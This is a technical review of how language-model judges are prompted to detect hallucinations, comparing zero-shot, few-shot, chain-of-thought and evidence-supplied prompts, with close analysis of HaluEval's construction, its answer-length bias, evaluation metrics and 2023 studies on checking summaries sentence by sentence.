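# Prompting language models to detect hallucinations: zero-shot instructions, examples, chain-of-thought and knowledge retrieval compared

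## What the judge is asked to do, and four ways of asking

Large language models sometimes write statements that are false or that the document they are summarizing does not support. Researchers call both hallucinations. A common way to find them is to ask a language model whether a text contains any. The model that checks the text is the judge, and the model that wrote it is the generator; one model can do both. Checking by prompt requires no training and no access to the generator's internals, so it works even when the generator is a commercial model whose weights are secret. But the results depend heavily on the wording and contents of the prompt. Researchers have mostly compared four ways of asking: with a bare instruction, with solved examples added, with a request to reason before the verdict, and with outside evidence added.

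### Support from a source, or truth about the world

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it happens to be true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover factual errors as well. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace this drift in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* and give an example of the confusion it causes. A prompt contains a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, London, and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is correct about the world but a hallucination when judged against the passage.

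A judge can do two kinds of checking. In source-grounded checking, it compares a text only with a document in the prompt. In world-knowledge checking, it compares the text with facts about the world, which come from its memory or from retrieved evidence. A working definition that covers both is that a hallucination is a claim in generated text that its source does not support or, if there is no source, a claim that is false or that nobody can verify.

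Researchers disagree about the last part of that definition. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts all unverifiable content as hallucination to give annotators a standard they can apply, and concedes that others disagree. Liu, Gangal and colleagues require the claim to be false, and would mark an unverifiable one "unknown". *HalluLens* (2025) departs further from common usage and reserves the word for content that conflicts with the user's input or the training data. Under that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. A judge that applies one definition loses points on a benchmark whose annotators applied another.

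Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a given body of evidence. Most benchmarks use yes-or-no labels, so undetermined claims have to be put in one group or the other. In source-grounded checking they count as hallucinations. In world-knowledge checking it depends on who wrote the labels.

The same change to a prompt can affect the two jobs quite differently. When a judge compares a summary with its document, everything relevant is already in the prompt. Outside evidence is at best redundant, and at worst it leads the judge to pass a detail that is true but absent from the document. When a judge checks a free-standing answer about the world, the only difficulty may be that it lacks a fact, which careful comparison cannot supply.

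### One item, four prompts

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of sound and hallucinated outputs, includes an item that shows what each way of asking contributes. The question is which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also called Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the hallucinated one is U.S. Highway 70. A short accompanying passage describes a nine-mile byway near Morehead, Kentucky, that drivers reach by Highway 60, and identifies US 60 as the historic Midland Trail.

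A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the item, with no solved examples. For the false answer it could read:

> Decide whether the answer below contains a hallucination, meaning false or unverifiable information. Reply only "yes" or "no". Question: Which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also called Midland Trail? Answer: U.S. Highway 70.

This gives the judge only a definition of the task, so any information about back roads in Kentucky has to come from its training.

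A few-shot prompt puts a few items with their correct verdicts ahead of the one in question. The usage here follows *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, which defines "few-shot" as a setting where the model sees a few demonstrations in its prompt while its weights stay as they are. The same instruction could continue:

> Question: In which city is the Prado Museum? Answer: Madrid. Verdict: no. Question: In which city is the Prado Museum? Answer: Spain. Verdict: yes. Question: Which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and also bears the name Midland Trail? Answer: U.S. Highway 70. Verdict:

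The examples show the judge how to label answers, but one about Madrid gives it no facts for checking an answer about Kentucky. The labelling convention can be odd. The answer "Spain" is vague rather than false, yet HaluEval's scheme for question answering treats an answer that is too general or too specific as a hallucination. Few judges would apply that rule if given only an instruction without examples.

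Examples also show the judge what format to answer in, so a few-shot prompt may score higher simply because fewer replies are unreadable. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors in answers based on tool calls, partly avoids this by requiring the same structured output with and without examples. HaluEval's standard judging prompt already contains solved examples, including the Zilpo Road question with its right answer, so its "plain" condition is actually few-shot.

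A chain-of-thought prompt asks for reasoning steps before the verdict:

> Decide whether the answer below contains a hallucination, meaning information that is false or impossible to verify. First work out which highway leads to Zilpo Road, then which highway is called Midland Trail, and compare both with the answer. Finish with "yes" or "no". Question: Which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also called Midland Trail? Answer: U.S. Highway 70.

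*HalluClean* (2025) credits chain-of-thought prompting to Wei and colleagues, who put worked reasoning into the examples in 2022, and the version without examples to Kojima and colleagues in the same year. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that the prompt for that version can be as short as "Let's think step by step". It also describes chain-of-thought as the opposite approach to retrieval, which brings in knowledge from outside.

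The request adds intermediate computation. Suppose a judge has no information about Zilpo Road but does have US 60 stored as the Midland Trail. Asked for a verdict at once, it may go wrong on the unfamiliar half of the question. If it takes the halves separately, the fact about US 60 is enough to show that the answer is wrong. A judge that lacks both facts gains nothing this way, and may write two confidently worded sentences before giving a verdict no better than chance.

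The evidence prompt supplies the missing information:

> Decide whether the answer below contains a hallucination, meaning information that the passage contradicts or does not support. Reply only "yes" or "no". Passage: The nine-mile byway begins south of Morehead, Kentucky, and U.S. Highway 60 gives access to it. Morehead lies on US 60 (the historic Midland Trail) and on Interstate 64. Question: Which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and also bears the name Midland Trail? Answer: U.S. Highway 70.

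The definition of the task also had to change. The judge is now doing something close to source-grounded checking, so the prompt has to specify whether the passage overrides the judge's own memory. The passage never mentions Zilpo Road by name but refers to "the nine mile byway", and the reader has to infer that this is the same road. On a very strict reading, the claim about access is undetermined, while the claim about the Midland Trail is contradicted. Even with the right page, a judge may have to make inferences, so a prompt that combines evidence with a request for reasoning could plausibly work better than either alone.

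### Evidence on hand and evidence to be found

The Zilpo Road passage is supplied evidence, meaning that the experimenters already know it bears on the claim. In practice, the judge or a search tool has to find the evidence, and this retrieved evidence may be irrelevant, wrong or missing. An experiment with supplied evidence therefore measures how well the judge reads, while one with retrieved evidence measures the reading and the search together.

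Some designs fall in between. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, the judge receives either the full paper under review or only passages selected from it by BM25, a keyword-based ranking method. These passages always come from the right paper, but BM25 can miss the relevant paragraph.

A judge that can search also needs a rule for interpreting empty results, because it may otherwise treat them as evidence of fabrication. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested judges on real and fabricated bibliographic references. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of the real references. With up to five database lookups per reference, it wrongly flagged 43.1%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase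 to how their setup used the lookups rather than to tool access itself.

### Reasoning that nobody asked for

A model writes chain-of-thought text when prompted to, whereas in thinking mode a model trained to reason does so before answering, without any request in the prompt. Anthropic introduced thinking mode in 2025 with its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. Users could turn it on to give the same model more time to reason, up to a set limit. Anthropic then treated the two methods as alternatives, so its documentation from that period still recommended chain-of-thought prompting for users who wanted a little reasoning with thinking mode off.

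The distinction has since become less clear. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers as of late 2026, current models determine on each request whether to think. An effort setting makes thinking more or less likely, but no level guarantees it. A sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" in the prompt also has an effect. A phrase that once produced visible chain-of-thought may therefore now work partly by making the model more likely to use thinking mode.

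This complicates comparisons between prompts, which assume that a model given a bare instruction answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested that assumption on mathematics and logic problems. They told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer. On average, 43% of the replies to two sets of mathematics problems ran past 16 tokens (a few words), and most of those long replies contained reasoning steps.

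The researchers then built a stricter baseline that forced a direct answer: they wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off 16 tokens later. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought than when it was only told to keep its answers short, and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. Only four of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined had constrained the direct answer at all.

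They also found that showing five solved problems with bare answers cut the share of long replies on grade-school mathematics from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points with ordinary prompts, but raised it by 2.87 points when reasoning was blocked in both conditions. A few-shot prompt can therefore teach a convention and suppress reasoning at the same time, and the raw score mixes the two effects. The numbers will not carry over to hallucination detection, which is a different task, and a yes-or-no verdict may elicit less unprompted working than an equation does. The mechanism probably does carry over, which is a reason for caution about any reported gain from chain-of-thought where nobody checked what the "direct" replies contained.

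### How much text one verdict covers

A judge can give a verdict on a whole response, on each sentence, or on each atomic claim, meaning a statement small enough to be simply true or false. For example, this reply contains one false claim: "The byway starts south of Morehead, a city in Rowan County on Interstate 64. Drivers reach it by U.S. Highway 70." A response-level verdict labels the whole reply "hallucinated". Sentence-level verdicts mark one of the two sentences as wrong. Claim-level verdicts mark one of four claims as wrong (the byway starts south of Morehead; Morehead is in Rowan County; Morehead is on Interstate 64; Highway 70 leads to the byway).

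*FActScore* (2023) made the atomic claim a popular unit. Its score is the share of claims in a text that a chosen knowledge source supports, so our reply would get 75%. The score ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for small units because one error in a long and mostly correct response is easy to overlook. It describes a checker that first copies claims out of the response word for word. If a model paraphrased a claim instead, it might correct an error, and the judge would then approve a sentence that the generator never wrote.

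Judging a response in small units can produce more false alarms on the response as a whole. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, and a response is flagged if any of its claims is. If the mistakes are independent, a response made of 20 sound claims is flagged about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

For these reasons, scores at different levels can't be compared. Belikova and Rykov stress that a claim-level score depends partly on how the text is split into claims. They also show that, even among benchmarks where the judge marks the hallucinated words, the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or sentences. Verdicts on claims can be combined into a verdict on the response, but a single "yes" for the response isn't enough to recover the verdicts on its claims.

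### Counting the mistakes

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) follows the usual convention of treating hallucinated items as the positive class, the one the judge is meant to detect. Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the judge flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the mean of its accuracy on hallucinated items and its accuracy on sound items, so blind guessing scores 50% whatever the proportion of hallucinated items.

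F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with the hallucinated items as the target and one with the sound items as the target.

Suppose a generator has written 1,000 answers, of which 100 are hallucinated. Judge A flags 90 of the hallucinated answers and 180 sound ones. Judge B flags 72 hallucinated answers and 18 sound ones. The last column shows the result of flagging every answer.

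| | Judge A | Judge B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 72/100 = 72% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 180/900 = 20% | 18/900 = 2% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | (90 + 80)/2 = 85% | (72 + 98)/2 = 85% | 50% |
| Precision | 90/270 = 33% | 72/90 = 80% | 10% |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

Judges A and B have the same balanced accuracy, but they differ for the person who has to read the flagged answers, because two in three of A's flags are false alarms, compared with one in five of B's. Which judge is better depends on how much harm a missed hallucination would do, so a hospital might well prefer A.

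Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide here because a judge that never flags anything scores 90%. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of fact-checking with language models, notes that standard classification metrics can mislead when one label is much more common than the other.

F1 is also problematic because it changes with the share of hallucinated items, even when the judge behaves identically. If the same two judges are tested on a benchmark where half of the answers are hallucinated, as is the case in many benchmarks, A's F1 rises to 0.86 and B's to 0.83, which reverses their ranking.

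Ties like the one in the table occur in practice. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, ran several judges on 2,675 answers with their source documents. Two of them, the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol and pplx, a model built to choose from a fixed list of verdicts, reached a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. However, gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 28.8% of sound answers and missed 5.9% of hallucinations, while pplx wrongly flagged 3.2% and missed 31.5%. Changing the prompt can likewise make a single judge flag more or fewer answers without making it any better at telling hallucinations from sound answers.

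Every comparison should include a baseline judge that flags every item as hallucinated, as *HalluScan* (2026) does. Its recall is perfect and its precision equals the share of hallucinated items, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). When half the items are hallucinated, this judge gets a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67 without reading any of them.

Some judges score barely higher on F1 than flagging everything would. In the main test by Kim and colleagues, 54% of the references were hallucinated, so flagging every reference would have scored about 0.70. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.73 but wrongly flagged 70% of the sound references. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of them, but it caught fewer than half of the hallucinated ones and scored 0.63, below the 0.70 for flagging everything. Kim and colleagues also calculated that if 2% of references were hallucinated, a more realistic rate, about one in six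 of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 of DeepSeek's.

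## HaluEval: three additions to one model's prompt

In the 2023 paper that introduced the HaluEval benchmark, Li and colleagues tested three additions to the standard prompt they used to have ChatGPT (OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo) detect hallucinations: background knowledge, a request for reasoning, and the correct answer for comparison. Background knowledge made ChatGPT much better at detecting hallucinations in question answering, asking for reasoning changed little, and providing the correct answer made it worse. How far these results generalize depends on how the benchmark's errors were produced.

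### How ChatGPT wrote the errors

Most of HaluEval is synthetic. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 items from each of three existing datasets: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage; OpenDialKG, which contains conversations grounded in factual knowledge; and CNN/Daily Mail, which contains news articles with summaries. Each item already had a correct answer, reply or summary, and ChatGPT used this and the source material to write a false version.

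The instructions specified which kinds of error ChatGPT should make. In question answering, it had to contradict the passage, misread the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't allow. In dialogue, it replaced one person or thing with another, for example by naming Steven Spielberg as the director of *The Dark Knight*. In summaries, it added a true detail that the article doesn't support, made up a false one, or contradicted the article.

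ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each output, one from the complete instruction and one after receiving the instruction piece by piece in a conversation. A second prompt then instructed it to pick the correct version. The solved examples in that prompt paired a right answer with a wrong one, but both versions it had to choose between were false, so ChatGPT kept the one that looked more like the truth. This produced 30,000 hallucinated samples.

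ChatGPT was then the judge in the prompt comparison, which may have disadvantaged it. With the standard prompt, Anthropic's Claude 2 did better than ChatGPT in question answering (69.78% against 62.59%) but worse in dialogue (64.73% against 72.40%).

The remaining 5,000 items are ChatGPT's ordinary responses to requests from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions. Li and colleagues sampled three responses per request and kept the 5,000 requests whose responses were least alike, on the theory that a model contradicts itself where it hallucinates. Three people labelled each response, with high agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811). By majority vote, 977 responses (19.5%) contained hallucinations. Because the selection favoured requests likely to produce hallucinations, this figure is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT hallucinated in normal use.

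### The strategy table and its baseline

For each synthetic item, the researchers showed the judge either the sound or the hallucinated output, chosen at random, so guessing would score about 50%. These are ChatGPT's accuracies:

| Prompt | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarization | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.59% | 72.40% | 58.53% | 86.22% |
| With knowledge | 76.83% | 73.80% | not run | 90.73% |
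| With chain-of-thought | 59.58% | 71.39% | 61.21% | 86.50% |
| With sample contrast | 49.19% | 68.67% | 49.46% | not run |

Summarization has no knowledge condition because the article is already in the prompt.

The standard prompt already contains solved examples, so the table has no result for an instruction without examples and can't show what effect the examples have. The built-in examples are easy to overlook. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists HaluEval as "0-shot", but the question-answering prompts are at least 2,463 characters long, which suggests that they still include the examples. The label probably means only that EvalScope adds no examples of its own.

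The baseline for general requests is also in doubt, because it is 86.22% in the strategy table but 79.44% in the paper's comparison of different models. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Knowledge adds 4.5 points and chain-of-thought 0.3 over the higher baseline, compared with 11.3 and 7.1 over the lower one.

Neither baseline is impressive, since 4,023 of the 5,000 responses contain no hallucination and a judge that always replied "No" would score 80.46%. Two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 80.42% and 80.40%, so they probably flagged almost nothing. Vicuna, an open-weight model, scored 19.48%, about what flagging everything would score. Accuracy on this part of HaluEval depends more on how readily a model answers "Yes" than on whether it can recognize a hallucination.

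For the three synthetic tasks, a rough split into misses and false alarms is possible, because Li and colleagues also counted the hallucinated samples that ChatGPT failed to recognize. There were 3,109 in question answering, 891 in dialogue and 3,868 in summarization. If these counts come from the same run as the accuracies, and half of the 10,000 items in each task were hallucinated, the standard prompt did roughly this:

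| Task | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 38% | 13% |
| Dialogue | 82% | 37% |
| Summarization | 23% | 6% |

On these estimates, ChatGPT missed most false answers and summaries, but wrongly flagged more than a third of the correct dialogue replies. An addition to the prompt could therefore raise accuracy in question answering and summarization just by making ChatGPT flag more text. The paper gives no such breakdown for the other three prompts, so readers can't check whether this happened.

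### What the knowledge was

The 14-point gain in question answering is the largest in the table. Li and colleagues say they supplied facts "retrieved from Wikipedia", but they don't print the prompt. Every question in HaluEval already comes with a passage, which ChatGPT was given when it wrote the false answer. *CHORD* (2026), a later work on hallucination detection, uses the passage as the item's context and tells models to answer strictly from it.

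Li and colleagues probably used the same passage. If so, the evidence they supplied was very favourable, because ChatGPT had written the false answer specifically to conflict with that text or go beyond it. A right answer may also appear in the passage word for word, as "U.S. Highway 60" does in the Zilpo Road item, so a judge could gain something just by matching strings. The result would then show that a judge is more accurate with the relevant passage in its prompt than from memory, but not whether it could have found the passage. Even with the knowledge in the prompt, nearly one verdict in four was wrong.

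Published "HaluEval QA" scores are also hard to compare because they may come from different tasks. A judge given the passage checks the answer against it, while one given Li and colleagues' standard prompt has to rely on memory.

In dialogue, knowledge added only 1.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that external knowledge can't easily expose a swapped name. Their own example makes this hard to accept, because the passage names Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight* and the false reply names Spielberg. Wrongly flagged correct replies may be the bigger problem. In the same example, the correct reply adds that Nolan directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*, which the passage doesn't mention, so a model that checks replies against the passage has a reason to flag it. If the estimates above are right, most of ChatGPT's mistakes in dialogue were already false alarms, and a passage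 that covers half of a reply won't prevent many of those.

The general requests came with no passages, so evidence for them had to be found by searching. That makes their column the closest of the four to real use, but it is also the one whose baseline is uncertain.

### Chain-of-thought with and without a document

Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.0 points in question answering and 1.0 in dialogue, but raised it by 2.7 in summarization. Li and colleagues propose that the reasoning interfered with the final verdict in the first two tasks, while in summarization the model could use logic to find contradictions between an article and its summary. The explanation for summarization is plausible because a model with the article in its prompt can compare the summary with it.

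The effects are small, though. With 10,000 items per task, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is at most about 0.7 points. The changes in question answering and summarization are therefore probably real for this model and this prompt. The drop in dialogue and the 0.3-point gain on general requests could be due to chance.

The cause is even less certain, because the chain-of-thought prompt is unpublished too. In the standard prompt, the answer "MUST" be "Yes" or "No", and the examples give verdicts without reasoning. Both work against a request for reasoning. Ariel and colleagues later found that examples with only answers suppress reasoning on mathematics problems, so some of ChatGPT's replies may have contained little reasoning. The researchers also tested each addition separately, so the table can't show whether reasoning would have helped in question answering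 once the judge had the passage.

The standard summarization prompt is also inconsistent. Its list of hallucination types includes true details that the article doesn't support, but the prompt also instructs the judge to base its verdict on "the world knowledge", which agrees with those details. A judge that gives more weight to world knowledge than to the list may not flag them.

The example in the prompt is also a poor guide. It gives an article about a neglected chameleon found at Marl Park, followed by a summary that places the animal in "a Cardiff park" and is labelled as hallucinated. HaluEval counts the reference summary for the same article as sound, yet that summary places the chameleon in Cardiff Bay, and the article as printed never mentions Cardiff. If many reference summaries contain details missing from their articles, even a perfect reader would score well below 100%.

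### Which errors ChatGPT missed

Li and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT missed hallucinations because it lacked the relevant knowledge or couldn't connect it to the text. They cite as evidence that, in each task, more than half of the hallucinations it missed were of the first type listed in the instructions, which they describe as factually correct but in conflict with the context.

The description fits the summaries but not the dialogues, where the first kind of hallucination replaces a name with a similar one and usually makes the reply false. Each kind's share of the misses is also misleading without its share of the samples. In dialogue, the first kind accounts for 52% of the misses but 83% of the samples, so ChatGPT was better at catching it than the other kinds. In summarization, the counts can't be right, since the paper reports 3,106 misses of a kind that has only 2,614 samples.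 Adding knowledge to the prompt did help in question answering, so missing knowledge was surely part of the problem there, but the breakdown by kind of error adds no support for the explanation.

### Why sample contrast is not few-shot prompting

For sample contrast, Li and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the ground truth, to test whether it could tell the right output from the hallucinated one. Both outputs belong to the item under test and neither is labelled, so the model has to choose between two candidates rather than decide whether a single answer is sound. The examples in a few-shot prompt are other items with verdicts attached, so the sample-contrast result doesn't show that few-shot examples do harm.

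ChatGPT performed at chance in question answering and summarization. Li and colleagues attribute this to false outputs that resembled the real ones so closely that the model could not tell them apart. If so, dialogue should have been the hardest task, because most of its false replies were made by swapping in a highly similar name. But ChatGPT did best on dialogue, scoring 68.67%.

A judge that sees both candidate answers has more information than a judge that sees one, so a lack of information can't explain the fall from 62.59% to 49.19% in question answering. ChatGPT may have favoured whichever answer came first or misunderstood the prompt, but there is no way to tell without seeing the prompt.

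### Answer length gives the labels away

Later work shows that the right and false answers to HaluEval's questions differ in length and wording. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tested a rule that always picks the shorter answer of each pair, and it was correct 95.9% of the time. The paper left HaluEval out of its main experiments because of this result and because people wrote the right answers while a model wrote the false ones. A simple classifier that saw only which words an answer contained, without the question or the passage, reached an AUROC of 0.966. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

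Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, found the same flaw. Across 10,000 answers from the question-answering task, word count alone separated right answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.970, because the right answers are mostly short names and the false ones are long sentences. The writing instruction allowed a false answer only about five more words than the right one, but ChatGPT's false answers were on average 11.6 tokens longer.

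Length can also help detect natural errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of length often matched elaborate detection methods on two open-weight models' answers to questions from three other datasets. But in the main comparison, the best of those methods reached an AUROC of only 0.83 when a language model judged which answers were correct, so 0.97 from a word count is a sign of how ChatGPT wrote the false answers. Belikova and Rykov argue more generally that how a benchmark is built determines which signals a detector can use.

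ChatGPT seems to have made little use of answer length in 2023, since a judge that flagged the longer answers would have scored far above 62.59%. Length therefore doesn't explain the low scores, and it may not have affected the three additions much. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses these questions to test few-shot prompts, because a judge could pick up the pattern from the examples and improve a great deal without checking any facts. The two solved examples at the start of the standard prompt fit the pattern. The answer "U.S. Highway 60" is marked as sound, and a 22-word answer about the lengths of two canals is marked as hallucinated.

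A detector trained on HaluEval has even more opportunity to learn the cue. Researchers were still training on it in 2026. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, for example, fine-tuned a small classifier on 21,000 samples from the three synthetic tasks.

### Later tests on the same questions

Scores on HaluEval from 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect answer length. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.726 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, and 0.753 after training it to detect hallucinations. Volodichev and colleagues got an F1 of 0.781 by applying a word-count rule to HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 answers of which 10,000 come from HaluEval. The sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but neither model score is high enough to rule out answer length as a major reason for it.

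*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) compared running times on HaluEval's question answering. KnowHalu, a pipeline that breaks a question into parts and gathers knowledge before judging, took about eight hours. HHEM, a specialized classifier, took ten minutes.

Volodichev and colleagues also built a fairer test by keeping equal numbers of sound and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length. This left 1,108 of the 10,000, which they combined with the other sources in HaluBench. They then gave nine open-weight models, each with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, the passage, question and answer, and asked for a one-word verdict with thinking mode off.

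The best of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reached an AUROC of 0.859 and an F1 of 0.755, compared with an F1 of 0.62 for flagging everything. Two much smaller Qwen3 models, prompted in the same way, did no better than flagging everything.

This test comes closer to comparing prompts with and without examples than the 2023 table does. The researchers tried four prompts on each judge, one of them with eight solved examples, and kept the prompt that did best on training data from three benchmarks. That was the prompt with examples for three of the nine judges, including Qwen3.5-9B, and a prompt without examples for the other six. The passage was always present and reasoning was always off, so the experiment doesn't retest the 2023 findings on knowledge and chain-of-thought. HaluEval supplies fewer than a fifth of the answers in the filtered set, so the scores depend mostly on the other sources.

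## Checking summaries against their source: two prompt comparisons from 2023

In HaluEval, asking ChatGPT to reason raised its accuracy on summaries by 2.7 points but lowered it on questions and dialogue. Two other studies from 2023 looked only at summaries. Both compared several judges and several ways of asking for reasoning. Neither tested added evidence, because the article is already in the prompt. In the first study, asking for reasoning usually made judges worse. In the second, it helped most judges, though not GPT-4, the strongest. The most reliable improvement came from having the judge check a long summary one sentence at a time.

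### Three ways to put the question

Chen, Gao and He (2023), in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Summaries with Large Language Models*, treated checking a summary as an inference question. Their direct prompt gave the article and then asked, "Can the following statement be inferred from the above document? Yes or No?" They called the summary a "statement" because the word "summary" led models to grade it as a summary in general instead of checking its facts.

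One summary in the data names "Space Invaders", the video game, as the founder of a Japanese wrestling organization. The article opens with the game, but the founder is Antonio Inoki, a politician and former wrestler. The model answered "No" to the direct prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt told it to find supporting evidence in the document before answering. The model wrote that Inoki was the founder and again answered "No".

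The third form, sentence-by-sentence prompting, gives the model the summary as a numbered list of sentences and asks for a verdict on each. Here the model rejected the sentence about the founder and accepted the next one, about Inoki's appearances in American wrestling.

The researchers ran each form zero-shot and with two examples, one sound and one hallucinated, which they picked at random. These are the balanced accuracies on SummEval, a set of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the zero-shot score first and the few-shot score second:

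| Judge | Direct | Evidence, then verdict | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 81.5 / 84.6 | 62.2 / 72.6 | 83.4 / 88.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | 61.3 / 76.4 | 56.1 / 72.1 | 76.6 / 86.3 |
| ChatGPT | 65.3 / 68.9 | 59.9 / 68.5 | 83.3 / 80.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 85.2 / 78.7 | 67.7 / 52.6 | 70.9 / 75.3 |

The first three are OpenAI models, and code-davinci-002 was meant for programming. Flan-T5 is an open-weight model with 11 billion parameters. The fifth judge was GPT-4. To save money, Chen and colleagues ran it on SummEval only sentence by sentence with two examples. It scored 88.8 in that setup, but the study can't show how GPT-4 responds to chain-of-thought.

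Only 79 of the 798 test summaries are hallucinated, so each score has a standard error of roughly two points. Checking sentence by sentence raised text-davinci-003's zero-shot score by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance, but lowered its chain-of-thought score by 19.3 points, which is too large a drop to be chance.

The best scores are also less useful than they look because hallucinations are rare. If text-davinci-003 was wrong equally often on sound and hallucinated summaries, its 88.0% score would mean that it flagged about 70 hallucinated summaries and 86 sound ones, so more than half of its flags were false alarms.

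### One sentence at a time

Splitting the summary helped ChatGPT most, by 18 points zero-shot. It helped code-davinci-002 by 15 points and hurt only Flan-T5.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistency in Summaries*, later tested the same idea with chain-of-thought in every prompt. They compared judging the whole summary at once with judging windows of a few sentences separately, where the summary counted as hallucinated if any window did. On DiaSumFact, a set of dialogue summaries, judging windows separately raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 70.1% to 76.6% and ChatGPT's from 58.9% to 65.8%.

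The benefit seems to depend on the length of the summary. On another set of dialogue summaries, which averaged 18 tokens, windows lowered ChatGPT's score from 65.6% to 62.1%. On government report summaries, which averaged nearly 400 tokens, windows raised the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and human scores from 0.20 to 0.46.

The people who label benchmarks may not apply the strict rule that a summary fails if any sentence in it fails. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. They then checked whether the strict rule or the average of the sentence verdicts better matched the labels on whole summaries. The average matched better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

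In one of the benchmarks, 40% of the summaries labelled as sound contained at least one sentence that all five judges flagged. A human reviewer checked a sample of 28 of these sentences and agreed with the judges on 22. A judge that works sentence by sentence would be marked wrong for correctly flagging such summaries. For CNN and Daily Mail summaries like those in SummEval, the share was 2%, so this probably didn't distort Chen and colleagues' table much.

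HaluEval's summaries also fitted the average better, but annotators can't be the reason, because every reference summary is labelled as sound and nobody checked them. All five judges flagged a sentence in 14% of these summaries, and the reviewer confirmed that 24 of 27 flagged sentences were unsupported. Some of the "false alarms" on HaluEval's summarization task therefore correctly identify unsupported sentences.

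### Where reasoning and examples helped

Chain-of-thought did worse than the direct prompt in all eight comparisons on SummEval. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries that stray further from the article's wording, it did better in 6 of 16 comparisons. On XSumFaith, which contains summaries from older systems, it raised text-davinci-003's score from 60.3% to 66.8% zero-shot and from 65.2% to 69.0% with examples. On XSumSota, which contains summaries from newer systems, it raised ChatGPT's score from 63.3% to 70.1% but lowered text-davinci-003's from 74.1% to 65.5%. XSumFaith has only 60 sound summaries and XSumSota has 200 summaries in all, so the smaller differences mean little.

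Chen and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought hurt because checking a summary is "less reasoning-intensive" than arithmetic or symbolic puzzles. The wording of the prompt may have contributed just as much. It instructed the judge to look for supporting evidence, and the article supports most of a summary that has only one wrong detail. A judge might therefore find support for most of a three-sentence summary and answer "Yes". One-sentence summaries leave less room for this mistake, which would fit the milder results on XSum. This explanation is a guess, because Chen and colleagues report recall for only one prompted judge, text-davinci-003, and only with its best prompt on each XSum benchmark, so recall can't be compared between prompts.

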